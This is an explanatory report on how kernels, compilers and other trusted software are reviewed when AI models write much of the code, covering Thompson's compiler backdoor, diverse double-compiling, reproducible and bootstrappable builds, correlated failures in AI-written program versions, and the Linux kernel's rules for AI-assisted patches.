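# Human review of AI-generated code in kernels, compilers and other trusted software

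## Trusted components and how they were reviewed before AI wrote code

A trusted component is a part of a system whose failure can break the guarantees of everything that depends on it. The main examples are operating-system kernels, compilers, language runtimes and proof checkers. A word processor, for instance, needs an operating system to run, a compiler to translate its source code, and often a runtime to manage its memory. A fault in the word processor may ruin a document, but a fault in the software it relies on can affect every program on the machine. For decades, people reviewed trusted components by reading each change before accepting it, testing the result, and fixing any faults they had missed. AI models now write much of the code around these components and often code inside them, so reviewers have more to read, and more of it has no human author they can question.

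### Kernels, compilers, runtimes and proof checkers

An operating-system kernel controls a computer's hardware and memory and keeps programs apart. To open a file, for example, a browser must send a request to the kernel, which checks the permissions and fetches the data. If the kernel gives one program access to another's memory, the second program cannot protect itself, because its own safeguards run on the same kernel. Cloud providers use KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, to run several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. PwnEscape is a flaw in KVM that opens a way from a virtual machine to its host; Linux Magazine lists it among recent Linux news in *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*. With such a flaw, a customer whose own virtual machine is secure could still be exposed to an attack from another customer's.

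A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. A fault that makes those instructions do something other than what the source code specifies is called a miscompilation. Suppose a compiler, under some rare combination of settings, turns "less than" into "less than or equal to". A programmer correctly checks that an index is less than the length of a list, but the compiled program still reads one item past the end. A reviewer will find nothing wrong in the source. Every other program with the same pattern, including the kernel, will have the same fault the next time someone builds it.

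A runtime is the software a program needs while it runs, such as a memory manager or a JavaScript engine with its libraries. A memory manager reclaims memory that the program has finished using. If it reclaims a block too early and reallocates it, two parts of the program overwrite each other's data. This can happen in any program that uses the runtime, even if the program's own code is correct.

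A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. People use proof checkers to confirm theorems or to confirm that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A soundness bug lets the checker accept a proof of something false. In standard logic, a false statement implies every other statement, so anyone who can get a proof of 0 = 1 accepted can then "prove" that any program is correct.

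Below, "kernel" alone means the operating-system kernel. The core of a proof checker is often called its proof kernel. In machine learning, a "kernel" is also a fast numerical routine on an AI chip, such as one that multiplies matrices, but those routines are a separate subject.

### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of all its trusted components. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. In the paper's example, a system decides whether to allow access to a file. Gathering the evidence may mean searching databases and contacting distant servers, any of which may be faulty. A very simple algorithm can then check whether the evidence justifies access,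 and only that algorithm, the encryption mechanism and its keys have to be in the trusted base. A failure outside the base can still make the system refuse access it should have granted, but it will not make the system grant access it should have refused.

Proof checkers are designed the same way. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, as long as a small program, the proof kernel, checks every step at the end. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from inside the Lean proof checker project, describes such a kernel as a few thousand lines long and places the AI that finds the proofs outside the trust boundary.

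NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* in its glossary as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce a security policy. The definition does not mention size, and what belongs in the base depends on the policy. If the policy is that users of one computer may not read each other's files, the kernel is inside the base and a web server running on it is outside. If the policy is that customers of a shop may not see each other's orders, the web server is inside too. A compiler fits the definition badly because it enforces nothing while the system runs, but it belongs in the base because a security check it mistranslates protects nobody. Calling a component "trusted" means only that other parts have to rely on it, whether or not it deserves to be relied on.

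In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which engineers still teach. The one most relevant to review is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that normal use does not reveal a fault that opens an improper path to data, because normal users do not try improper paths. Reviewers have to look for such faults line by line, which is feasible only when there are few lines. Linux, at nearly 42 million lines according to Linux Magazine, is far from this ideal. Much of that code is drivers for particular devices, and any one computer loads only a fraction of them, but a loaded driver usually runs with full kernel privileges.

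Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the privileges that the task requires. This limits the damage from an accident. It also shortens an audit, because someone investigating how a privilege might have been misused needs to examine only the programs that have it.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single mistake, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a missile that two parties must agree to launch. In code review, the person who wrote a change holds one key and the reviewer holds the other. This works only if the reviewer uses their own judgement, because a reviewer who approves everything in effect lets the other person merge changes alone.

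Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at a design. Many systems have violated them for decades. Dino Dai Zovi, quoted in Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, argues that AI makes such violations riskier. If attackers can find and exploit flaws 10 to 100 times more easily, an oversized trusted base becomes a correspondingly larger liability. The multiplier is a guess, and the blog's author builds a product around small trusted bases, but the argument that the risk grows seems right.

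### The path of a patch

Linux is a good example of ordinary review because its developers work in public and have documented their process. Suppose a developer notices that a network driver mishandles very short messages and wants to write a patch, a proposed change to the code, to fix it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, the developer starts with design, deciding what the patch has to achieve and how. The documentation recommends doing this in the open, since a mistaken approach takes far less work to correct before anyone has written the code.

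The developer then adds a line beginning "Signed-off-by" and sends the patch to a mailing list. According to the documentation for Gerrit, a code-review tool, which borrows the kernel's text, submitters add this line to certify that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. Kernel developers introduced the line to track who did what as patches move through several layers of people. A sign-off can expose an ownership problem and gives people someone to contact when the code fails, but it doesn't certify that the code works.

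Other developers on the list comment on the patch, and eventually a maintainer, who can accept or reject patches to part of the project, adds it to a collection of changes for that part. Maintainers pass their collections upward, rarely through more than two or three links, to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and is the only person who can merge patches into its main version. Torvalds cannot read every patch, and he directly picked only 112 of the more than 9,500 in one 2011 release. For the rest, each person relies on the judgement of the one below, an arrangement called a "chain of trust" in the Linux kernel documentation. So very few people may read a given patch closely, and most of them have other jobs.

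A good human reviewer catches problems that no automated tool looks for, such as a fix that treats a symptom and leaves the cause, or a patch that adds behavior that does not belong in the kernel. Reviewers are worse at noticing omissions, such as a missing check, and effects on distant code that the patch does not show.

Automated tests run alongside human review. Many projects use continuous integration, which *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes as automatically building and testing changes before a project accepts them. Linux also has a combined tree, linux-next, which merges all the maintainers' pending work so that conflicts between patches show up early. Tests are good at catching old faults that return, but they often miss faults that nobody anticipated. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* points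 out that tests miss an error when they rest on the same wrong assumption as the code. Its example is an encryption routine that always gives the right answer but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. The routine passes every test that compares answers, yet an attacker who can time it precisely can learn about the key.

Fuzzing can catch some of the failures that nobody imagined. A fuzzer runs a program on random inputs, often millions of them, and watches for signs of failure. For a kernel, the inputs are sequences of requests like those a program might make. In the network driver example, a fuzzer may well generate the very short message that the original author never considered. But it needs a visible sign of failure, such as a crash, a freeze or an alarm from a memory-checking tool. It misses a wrong answer that looks reasonable unless it has something to compare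 it with. However long it runs, it tests only the inputs it generates, whereas a formal proof can cover every input.

Torvalds accepts new features during a "merge window" of about two weeks. He then publishes release candidates, or trial versions, roughly weekly for six to ten weeks, during which only fixes should go in. People run the candidates on their own machines, which tests them with hardware and habits that no test laboratory has. The main measure of readiness is the list of regressions, things that worked before a change and fail after it. This testing is good at exposing drivers that stop working but bad at exposing security holes because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, using a system properly does not reveal them. Most releases go out with a handful of known regressions, because a delay would increase the number of changes waiting for the next release. After the release,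 far more people run the code and find new problems, and a separate team issues corrections.

A serious bug can still get through all of these checks, as Heartbleed did in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. One OpenSSL feature let a computer send a short message, state its length, and receive the same message back to confirm that the connection was alive. The code copied back as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking that the message was really that long. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* says that the bug went unnoticed through "two years of code review", exposed the private messages of millions of people to theft, and cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars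 to repair.

To find the bug, a reviewer would have had to notice a missing comparison. Tests passed when messages stated their length correctly, and ordinary users saw no problem. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes could have sent a false length and still missed the bug, because the server usually replied and kept running. "Two years of code review" perhaps overstates the scrutiny, since for most of that time the code was merely public, which doesn't mean anyone read it.

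Linux has had many less serious cases. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that developers fixed roughly 500 listed vulnerabilities per release through much of the 6.x series and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, an increase due mainly to people searching the existing code with AI tools. Many of the vulnerabilities they found were minor or in obscure drivers, but the older ones had passed through the whole process described above.

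### How much code AI now writes

Machine-written code is code that an AI model produced, whether or not a person later edited it. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was machine-written, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief has said more than 90%, and Microsoft's chief executive has said 20% to 30% for the code in its repositories and some projects. Thubron collects these and other figures in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* and warns that they are not always comparable, since some companies count new code and others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted.

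EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the industry. The closest estimate comes from a Sonar survey, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted, on average, 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

GitHub, the largest host of shared code, can observe activity on its site directly. AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. They started 17% of the proposed changes on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40% to 44% of accepted changes in Rust, Python and TypeScript, and in 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. C++ is relevant here because many compilers and JavaScript engines are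 written in it. By September, projects were accepting 90% of the changes agents started within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other changes. In February, the rate for agents' changes had been slightly lower than for the others. The shift could reflect better code or less careful review.

The share of Linux changes written with AI is unknown. The project asks contributors to label AI-assisted patches, and in April 2026 LWN (2026), a news site that covers the kernel, found the label on 105 of the more than 12,000 changes then waiting. That is under 1%, but it excludes any AI-assisted patches that contributors didn't label. In total, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the February release, in *Development statistics for 6.19*. The October release had 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever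 and delivers faster storage*.

AI authorship explains only part of that growth. In August Torvalds attributed many of the extra fixes to reviews by AI tools. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) describes how these tools report bugs in existing code, while people write and submit the fixes. At Google, by contrast, engineers approve code that models write.

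Writing, designing, reading and answering for code are separate activities that used to go together. Writing is producing the text of the code. Designing is deciding what a component must do, what it guarantees to the software above it, and where its boundaries lie. Reading is working through the text closely enough to judge it. Answering for code means putting one's name to it and dealing with the consequences when it fails. A programmer who wrote a patch by hand had normally designed it and could hardly avoid reading it, so a maintainer could treat the programmer's signature as good evidence of all three.

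That inference fails with machine-written code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said of working with a coding model, "I ‘Accept All’ always, I don’t read the diffs anymore" (a diff shows what a change adds and removes). Karpathy was more careful with code that mattered, and wrote one serious project by hand. But a submitter can put the same sign-off on a patch they accepted unread as on one they studied for a week, and the maintainer can't tell from the sign-off which it was.

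## Why reading the source code is not enough

A maintainer who doubts a sign-off can read the patch, but the computer runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler has produced from the source code. The compiler is also a binary, built with an earlier compiler. A fault can pass from one binary to the next without appearing in any source file.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He built it up in three steps, starting with a puzzle that students used to set each other, which was to write a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source. Such a program is easy for another program to write, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

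The second step concerns a compiler written in the language it compiles, as the C compiler was. C programmers write certain characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\n` for a new line. The compiler's source code for handling this was circular, since it amounted to "on reading a backslash and an n, return `\n`". This worked because the existing compiler binary already contained the number for a new line and copied it into the next binary.

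Thompson then considered adding `\v` for a vertical tab. The same kind of circular line fails to compile at first, because the existing compiler binary has no number for `\v`. So the programmer writes the number itself, 11, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the source will compile. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each compiler binary contains it and copies it into the next one it compiles.

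In the third step, Thompson used this for harm. He changed the compiler so that it recognized the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and produced a version that also accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change. When the compiler compiled itself, this change used the self-copying trick to put both changes into the new binary. Once that doctored binary was installed, he could delete both changes from the compiler's source. The source of both programs was then clean, but anyone who rebuilt the compiler with the doctored binary would still get a compiler with both faults.

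An auditor could read the compiler's binary instead, but an industrial compiler contains far too many instructions for people to review repeatedly and in depth. The auditor would also need tools to display the binary, and Thompson pointed out that an attacker could corrupt an assembler, a loader or even the processor's microcode in the same way. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from using untrusted code.

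Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force report that he could no longer trace. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) identifies the report as Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an earlier operating system. Karger and Schell had noticed that the Multics PL/I compiler was written in PL/I, so a trap door in the compiler could survive recompilation.

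The lecture shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone has carried it out. The vertical tab example shows that a hidden fault can also arise without an attacker. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake and then replaced it with `\v` as planned, the compiler would have kept producing the wrong character, even though its source looked correct.

### Compiling the compiler twice

One obvious defense is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler and compare the two binaries. They will almost certainly differ even if nothing is wrong, because two good compilers choose different instructions for the same source. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, gets around this with a second compilation. Call the suspect binary A, its source S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A's makers built it from S with an earlier copy of A, the procedure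 is:

1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, B1.
2. Compile S with B1, which gives another, B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 contains different instructions from A because T generated them. But if both are faithful translations of S, they behave the same way and should produce identical output from identical input. In step 2 the input is S, which A's makers also compiled to build A, so B2 should match A exactly. If A's makers built it with an older version of the compiler, step 1 uses that version's source instead.

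In the example of the mistyped vertical tab, S is correct, but A contains 12, the code for a form feed, instead of 11. T comes from another team and has the right number. In step 1, T reaches the circular line in S and fills in 11, so B1 contains 11. In step 2, B1 fills in 11 again, so B2 has 11 where A has 12, and the comparison fails. Thompson's password fault would show up too, because A never runs during the procedure and so cannot insert anything into B2.

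The method rests on a few assumptions. Builds must be repeatable, because a compiler that writes the time of day into its output will produce a different result on each run. T must be able to compile S, which limits the choice of T when S uses unusual features of its language. T must also not have the same hidden fault as A. It may have other bugs, run slowly or produce slow programs, as long as it compiles S correctly. Finally, the machine that runs the three steps must not tamper with them.

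Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers. Two were small and sound, one was a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted, and the fourth was GCC, the large C compiler that builds most Linux systems. Wheeler failed many times before getting GCC to match, partly because of the directory in which the build put its results and an outdated way of calling a standard command. With the small C compiler, tcc, Wheeler ran into an ordinary defect in the handling of 8-bit values. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, though most mismatches are likely to have ordinary causes.

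A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, which by Wheeler's definition means that running the binary always does what the source specifies. It doesn't show that the source is correct. If S contains a mistake that turns "less than" into "less than or equal to", then A, B1 and B2 will all contain it, and all the comparisons will succeed. The same is true of a back door that somebody wrote openly into S, hoping no reviewer would notice. People still have to review the source after a successful comparison, but they can be confident that the machine runs what they are reading.

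### Reproducible builds

Meeting Wheeler's first assumption turned out to take years of work. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. Timestamps are the most common obstacle, followed by the names of folders on the build machine.

Most people who use open-source software, not only compilers, install binaries that somebody else compiled, and they can't tell whether those binaries match the published source. If the build is reproducible, several independent parties can rebuild the program and compare their results with the file that users download. If an intruder has altered that file on the build server, the rebuilt copies won't match it.

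Debian, a large Linux distribution, has made the most visible progress. In its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, and simple fixes to common tools raised that to 67% within months, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). By May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release, and packages from 512 sources still failed. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that aren't reproducible and existing ones that no longer are. Packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, and Levsen notes that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

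Other collections are much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, summarizes a study of 12,180 popular releases from the main Python package index. Only 15.4% of the packages rebuilt by one automated tool and 19.1% of those rebuilt by another were identical to the published files. Many of the differences were harmless, and after the researchers normalized them away, 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds from equivalent source counted as equivalent. Another team retried 18,904 once-reproducible app versions from F-Droid, a collection of Android apps. They could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical. Most of the failures happened because software needed for the build was no longer available, so a project that wants people to be able to check its binaries in ten years has to keep old tools as well as old source.

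Reproducibility alone doesn't stop Thompson's attack. If everyone who rebuilds `login` uses the same doctored compiler, they all get the same doctored `login`, and the matching results make them more confident, wrongly, that it is safe.

### Building everything from a readable seed

Another approach is to stop relying on an inherited compiler binary. A bootstrappable build starts from a program so small that a person can check every byte. That program is used to build a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to a modern compiler. The Linux distribution GNU Guix used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, including GCC, and its manual calls auditing them "next to impossible". In 2023 Guix replaced them with a 357-byte program.

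The seed, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Someone can check it by comparing each byte with a commented listing. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes the later steps. The seed builds a series of assemblers, each a little more convenient than the last, and then a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler builds Mes, an interpreter of about 5,000 lines for the language Scheme, which runs a fuller C compiler written in Scheme. This second compiler builds TinyCC, which leads to a very old version of GCC, then to newer ones, and eventually to more than 22,000 packages.

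The one large exception in 2023 was a 25 MiB binary that controlled the first builds and was tens of thousands of times the size of the seed. The bootstrap steps also ran on an existing Linux kernel. *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the seed was down to 181 bytes and related projects had replaced the Linux binary with a minimal kernel. Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote Mes, did not claim to have solved Thompson's problem completely but thought the work was close.

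The approach has since spread. In *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Jansen built NixOS, another Linux distribution, from a seed in about 17 hours on a virtual machine. *Please review the draft for January's report* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026) notes that the NixOS package collection added the bootstrap in January 2026. Jansen acknowledges that the Rust compiler still came from a ready-made binary, since nobody had added the existing Rust bootstrap to the collection. The hardware, firmware and source code also had to be sound. Building from source offers no protection when the source itself is malicious, and Jansen gives the example of the back door discovered in 2024 in xz-utils, a widely used compression package.

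### Letting anything produce the proof

All of these techniques lead back to source code, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read closely. It helps that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Most people would need a while with pencil and paper to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they could check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in under a minute. The check is just as reliable whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a program full of bugs.

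A formal proof in mathematics is a list of statements in which each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, allows "Q" to follow from "P" and "if P then Q". Choosing the right statements may take years of work or a very large computer, but a proof checker can confirm mechanically that each step follows the rules. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the early proof-checking language Automath, requires that a small, simple program, called a proof kernel, be able to check a proof independently of whatever found it.

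A proof that can be checked independently is the best reason to worry less about machine-written code, but most code comes without one. A compiler's source code is not a proof that the compiler is correct. Someone would first have to write a specification, and then a person or a program would have to prove that the compiler meets it. Even then, a checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong specification.

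Thompson's argument also applies to a proof checker, because the checker is itself a binary that some compiler produced. A doctored compiler could in principle recognize the checker's source and build a version that accepts one particular false proof. The checker's small size helps here too, because people can rewrite a few thousand lines in another language and build them with another compiler, as they have done for Lean. An attacker would then have to corrupt every version so that each accepts the same false proof.

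### Whether programs from one model fail separately

AI agents have written a working C compiler, so a compiler's source code may now come from a model. Reviewers can at least find a model's mistakes by reading that code, whereas Thompson's backdoor did not appear in the source. But Thompson suggested that when people cannot verify a program, it may matter more to trust those who wrote it. That advice is hard to follow if a model wrote the code and the submitter accepted it unread. However, models also make it easier to write a second compiler, or a second version of almost any program, and compare it with the first. The comparison is less useful if both versions make the same mistakes.

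Engineers asked this about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This appealed to safety engineers because if each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

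*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on 15 mostly geometric conditions. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and then ran on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The study rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, particularly in the geometry.

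This can happen without the programmers copying each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each programmer independently gets a hard input wrong 10% of the time, and that nobody gets an easy one wrong. Each program fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. An ambiguous specification makes shared failures more likely, because people with similar training tend to resolve the ambiguity in the same way.

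Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly to the paper. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and had not shown that extra versions are useless. For the most critical software, though, the argument for extra versions depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming it. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion inputs, and testers would need to run far more inputs than that to confirm it.

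In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million-input trial, and used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

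The cause was often the same error. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle that passes through only two of them will contain the third. This mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, and in programs from different companies' models. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

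Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the technique. It is good evidence, but the averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed at least once, since voting could not prevent a failure when two of the three programs made the same mistake about circles.

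Voting among several programs helps less when they all come from the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if they had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the share was 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Programs also failed together more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, where people most want a second opinion.

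Most of the models in that study were small or old, and better ones may make fewer mistakes of every kind. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but separate attempts by the same strong model still failed together. Nogueira and colleagues also examined the faults by hand and found that programs failing on different inputs often had the same underlying error, so test results can make a set of programs look more varied than it is.

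In diverse double-compiling, T should not come from the same model as the compiler being checked. T has to translate only one source correctly, which is a milder requirement than in N-version programming, but two compilers from the same model can share an error. If the model gave both of them 12 for the vertical tab instead of 11, B1 and B2 would both contain 12, and the comparison with A would succeed. Agreement between two such compilers is therefore weak evidence, though a disagreement between machine-written compilers is still valuable because it means that at least one of them is wrong or the specification is unclear.

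An older compiler is a better choice, and Wheeler lists a difference in age among the ways to make T diverse. A compiler from before S existed is very unlikely to contain a trap aimed at S. If it also predates language models, no model wrote its mistakes, although a model may have learned the same mistakes from code of that period. The old GCC in the Guix chain, version 2.95.3, dates from 2001 and cannot produce code for RISC-V, a newer family of processors, so the developers had to adapt later versions to support it. A new language has no old compiler to use.

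## Rules that kernel and compiler projects have written for AI-assisted code

Comparing compilers can show that a binary matches its source, but somebody still has to judge the source and take responsibility for it. Since 2024, kernel and compiler projects have written rules about who may submit AI-generated code and what that person must do first. Linux and the compiler project LLVM accept such code if a person takes responsibility for it. GCC declines most of it, and a few projects ban it. What contributors do may differ widely from the written rules. In Linux, so few people followed one of the rules that the maintainers agreed to drop it within a year.

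### What the Linux kernel requires

The main text is *AI Coding Assistants*, a short page in the Linux kernel documentation that first shipped with Linux 7.0. It begins by requiring AI-assisted patches to go through the same process as any others and their code to be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, Linux's license.

An AI agent may not add a Signed-off-by line, because the line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, and only a human can legally do that.

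The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility, which goes further than the sign-off alone. But the page doesn't define "review" or ask for evidence of it, so a maintainer still can't tell whether the submitter studied the patch or only skimmed it.

The page also required contributors to disclose AI assistance with a tag in the patch's description. In the 7.0 version, the tag named the AI tool and the model, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", followed by any specialized analysis tools. Contributors were to leave out editors, compilers and other basic tools. The project's main guide to submitting patches had a matching clause, which warned that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". Layton (2026) later proposed deleting that clause.

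A later version of the page, current in August 2026, adds nine steps for an AI assistant that looks for bugs. The assistant must first read all of the process documentation, not just passages found by keyword search. It then records the exact version of the code and looks for a bug. For anything that isn't trivial, it tries to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and it stops if the bug turns out not to be real. Next it must write a fix, build it and test it, and discard any fix that fails. It describes the working fix in a message that names the change that introduced the bug, and it identifies the responsible maintainers. It must also list anything it could not build, test or reproduce. Finally, it judges whether the bug is a security vulnerability and hands everything to the developer using it, because it must never send anything itself.

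These steps are meant to reduce the time maintainers had been losing to unverified reports and untested fixes. They are also easier to check than the duty to review, because a maintainer can run a reproducer but can't see whether a submitter read the code.

In November 2026 Torvalds merged new instructions for reporting security bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), people who find a bug with AI should send the fix through the public patch process and give the reproducer only to the maintainers. The kernel's security team had noticed that several researchers tend to find the same bug with AI, often on the same day, so keeping the fix secret would protect nobody. According to the guide, people should doubt the bug exists if the reproducer doesn't work or the tool can't produce one.

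Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer who maintains long-term versions of Linux, plans to add more instructions for AI agents to the kernel's source. Antipov (2026), in *Linux готовится принять искусственный интеллект в команду разработчиков*, describes a first set of five. One helps an agent trace the change that introduced a bug, so that the fix can reach every supported version that contains it. Labels in the fixes name that change, but 15% to 20% of them may be wrong, according to one estimate at an October meeting. Programmers often name the last change to a faulty line instead of following its history. Torvalds may consider the instructions in late December, for Linux 7.5. They would not let agents approve changes.

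### How Linux adopted and dropped its disclosure tag

The argument over disclosure began with one of Levin's own patches, for Linux 6.15. Levin had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind current coding tools, to write the patch and its description, and had not disclosed this. Corbet (2025) traces the debate to a conference talk that Levin gave in June 2025. A Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews says the patch worked but caused a performance regression that reviewers and testers had missed. Torvalds acknowledged that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it had no AI label.

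In July 2025 developers discussed a proposed tag for disclosing AI assistance. Konstantin Ryabitsev argued on the mailing list that this information belonged in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches, not in the permanent record of each change. By November developers still had not agreed, and Cook wanted to leave the tag out of the documentation until they had met in person.

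They discussed it at that year's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 senior kernel developers. In January 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer, pressed for wording against "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written submissions. Torvalds replied that documentation would never stop it, because the people who send slop don't label it. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he wanted the page to treat AI as a tool and stay out of the wider argument. The 7.0 page largely followed that view but included the tag.

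By July some maintainers wanted to remove the tag. Jeff Layton of Red Hat argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, disagreed. In an exchange that Layton (2026) quotes, he proposed getting people to follow the rule. He wanted to know, when reviewing patches, whether an LLM had been used, but didn't care which model.

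Brauner (2026) addressed the complaint about advertising with a patch that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which is why the August page differs from the one in 7.0. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, hesitated to apply the patch without a clear consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before accepting them. David Hildenbrand drafted a version that would have added a few words on what the LLM did, such as "translate patch description" or "generate most of the code", and Stoakes (2026) supported it. The August page gives both kinds of patch the same tag, though a reviewer would treat them very differently.

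Few people used the tag in any form. Linux Stans, citing LWN's count, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had one. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics drivers, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. His guess is about people, not changes, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that many AI-assisted patches had no tag. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use of AI because they feared a backlash.

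A tag for AI-assisted patches can mislead reviewers if most people who should add it don't. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are AI-assisted and 10 of those have the tag. Then 50 of the 90 untagged patches are AI-assisted, so a reviewer who assumes untagged patches are human work is wrong more than half the time. The tags would also be a poor basis for comparing bugs in human and AI-assisted code, because contributors who follow a disclosure rule may be more careful in other ways.

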